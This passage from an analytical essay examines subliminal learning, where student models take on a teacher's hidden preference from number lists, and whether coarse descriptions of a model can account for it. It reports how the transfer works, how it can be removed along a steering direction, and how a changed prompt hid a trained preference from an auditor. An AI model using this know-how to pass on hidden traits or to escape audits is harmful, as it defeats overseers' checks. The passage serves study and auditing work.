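In the experiments with number lists, the shared starting point still made a large difference. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any untreated student did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the data differed, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 percentage points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token instead of from finished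 text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues also replaced all the numbers in the lists with random ones, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. In Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal was in these frequencies. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably mattered more.

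Conflicting results show that subliminal learning depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The title goes too far, since Tang and colleagues did observe the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model.

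Subliminal learning is mainly evidence against the choice of coarse variables. If we describe the training data by their meaning, the number lists from a cat-loving teacher and an ordinary teacher are the same, yet they produce different students. This happened in nearly every run of the same-model experiments, so it is not a rare worst case. Unrelated variations in the numbers may still be harmless on average, because the effect comes from variations that share a source.

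### Which words, and where the text is cut

The experiments by Nief and colleagues also show that a few words in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using the prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf 97.9% of the time. When the prompt said instead that the student was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, it named the wolf 0.9% of the time. An auditor who used only the second prompt would have concluded that the student had no preference for wolves.

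Even identical wording can reach a model in different forms. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens before the first layer, so the model does not receive letters or digits directly. "Strawberry" may be split into two or three tokens, and to count its r's a model must have learned how each token is spelled. Language models were notorious for miscounting them even after they could write fluent essays.

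Arithmetic has a similar problem. Some tokenisers cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. They split 7654 into "765" and "4", and 82345 into "823" and "45". The first token of 7654 counts tens, while the first token of 82345 counts hundreds. To add the numbers, the model has to use the length of each to work out the place value of its tokens. With commas, 7,654 and 82,345 split at the thousands, so "654" and "345" line up. The commas don't change the sum, but they change the computation the network has to do, and any mistake in the answer carries over into reasoning that uses it.

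Words and numerical values are incomplete as coarse variables because they leave out the token boundaries, which can determine whether the model answers correctly. The boundaries do not always matter. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for sums written in digits worked nearly as well on the same sums written in words, although those sums used small numbers.

### Can a better description absorb the exceptions?

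A defender of separation of scales can reply that all of these cases require better coarse variables. Token boundaries are the easiest to add, because the tokeniser is a known program that anyone can run in advance.

No model that Yu and colleagues examined had more than six super weights, and looking for them takes only a single run on one prompt. Keeping these weights exact also allowed the others to be rounded more coarsely. A description with six extra numbers is still far simpler than one with seven billion. Models that route each token to a few of many experts may have a similar weak point, since *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small set of experts plays a pivotal role. The description could include those experts too.

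For subliminal learning, the best support for this reply is *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). They compared a teacher's activity with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference as a direction. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The student learned a closely aligned direction, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the new preference. If this holds generally, one extra variable captures most of what the meaning of the data doesn't explain.

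In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the student learned to imitate a vector when they created the teacher's preference by adding that vector to its activity, but not when they used a written instruction. Some of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from the choice of vector, because Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the instruction itself. But a different choice of prompt would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a vector directly on the numbers from instructed teachers.

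Adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. The result suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. The student's new preference may therefore be simple to describe at a coarse level, even if no coarse description of the data would predict it.

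The defender's reply that fine detail is irrelevant, apart from some exceptions, becomes empty if researchers add exceptions only after they have caused a failure, because the same could then be said of any system. To avoid this, researchers need a rule that identifies the exceptions in advance and a list short enough to keep the description coarse. They also need to try to break the model by changing everything not on the list. Greenspan and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring a bound on the influence of whatever the description omits.

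Searching for failures cannot supply such a bound. A model with seven billion weights has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to test for joint effects, let alone every larger set. The rule for finding super weights meets part of the standard because it identifies candidates from activity before anyone removes them, but it does not show that the remaining weights are safe to remove together.

The rule for subliminal learning also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that a preference was more likely to pass to a student if adding its direction to the original model produced that preference. Preferences for the four animals whose directions had no effect did not transfer at all. But an auditor can use this rule only for preferences they have thought to test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's numbers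 can strengthen a different preference more than the teacher's own, so an auditor who knows what the teacher was told to love may still not know what the student will learn.
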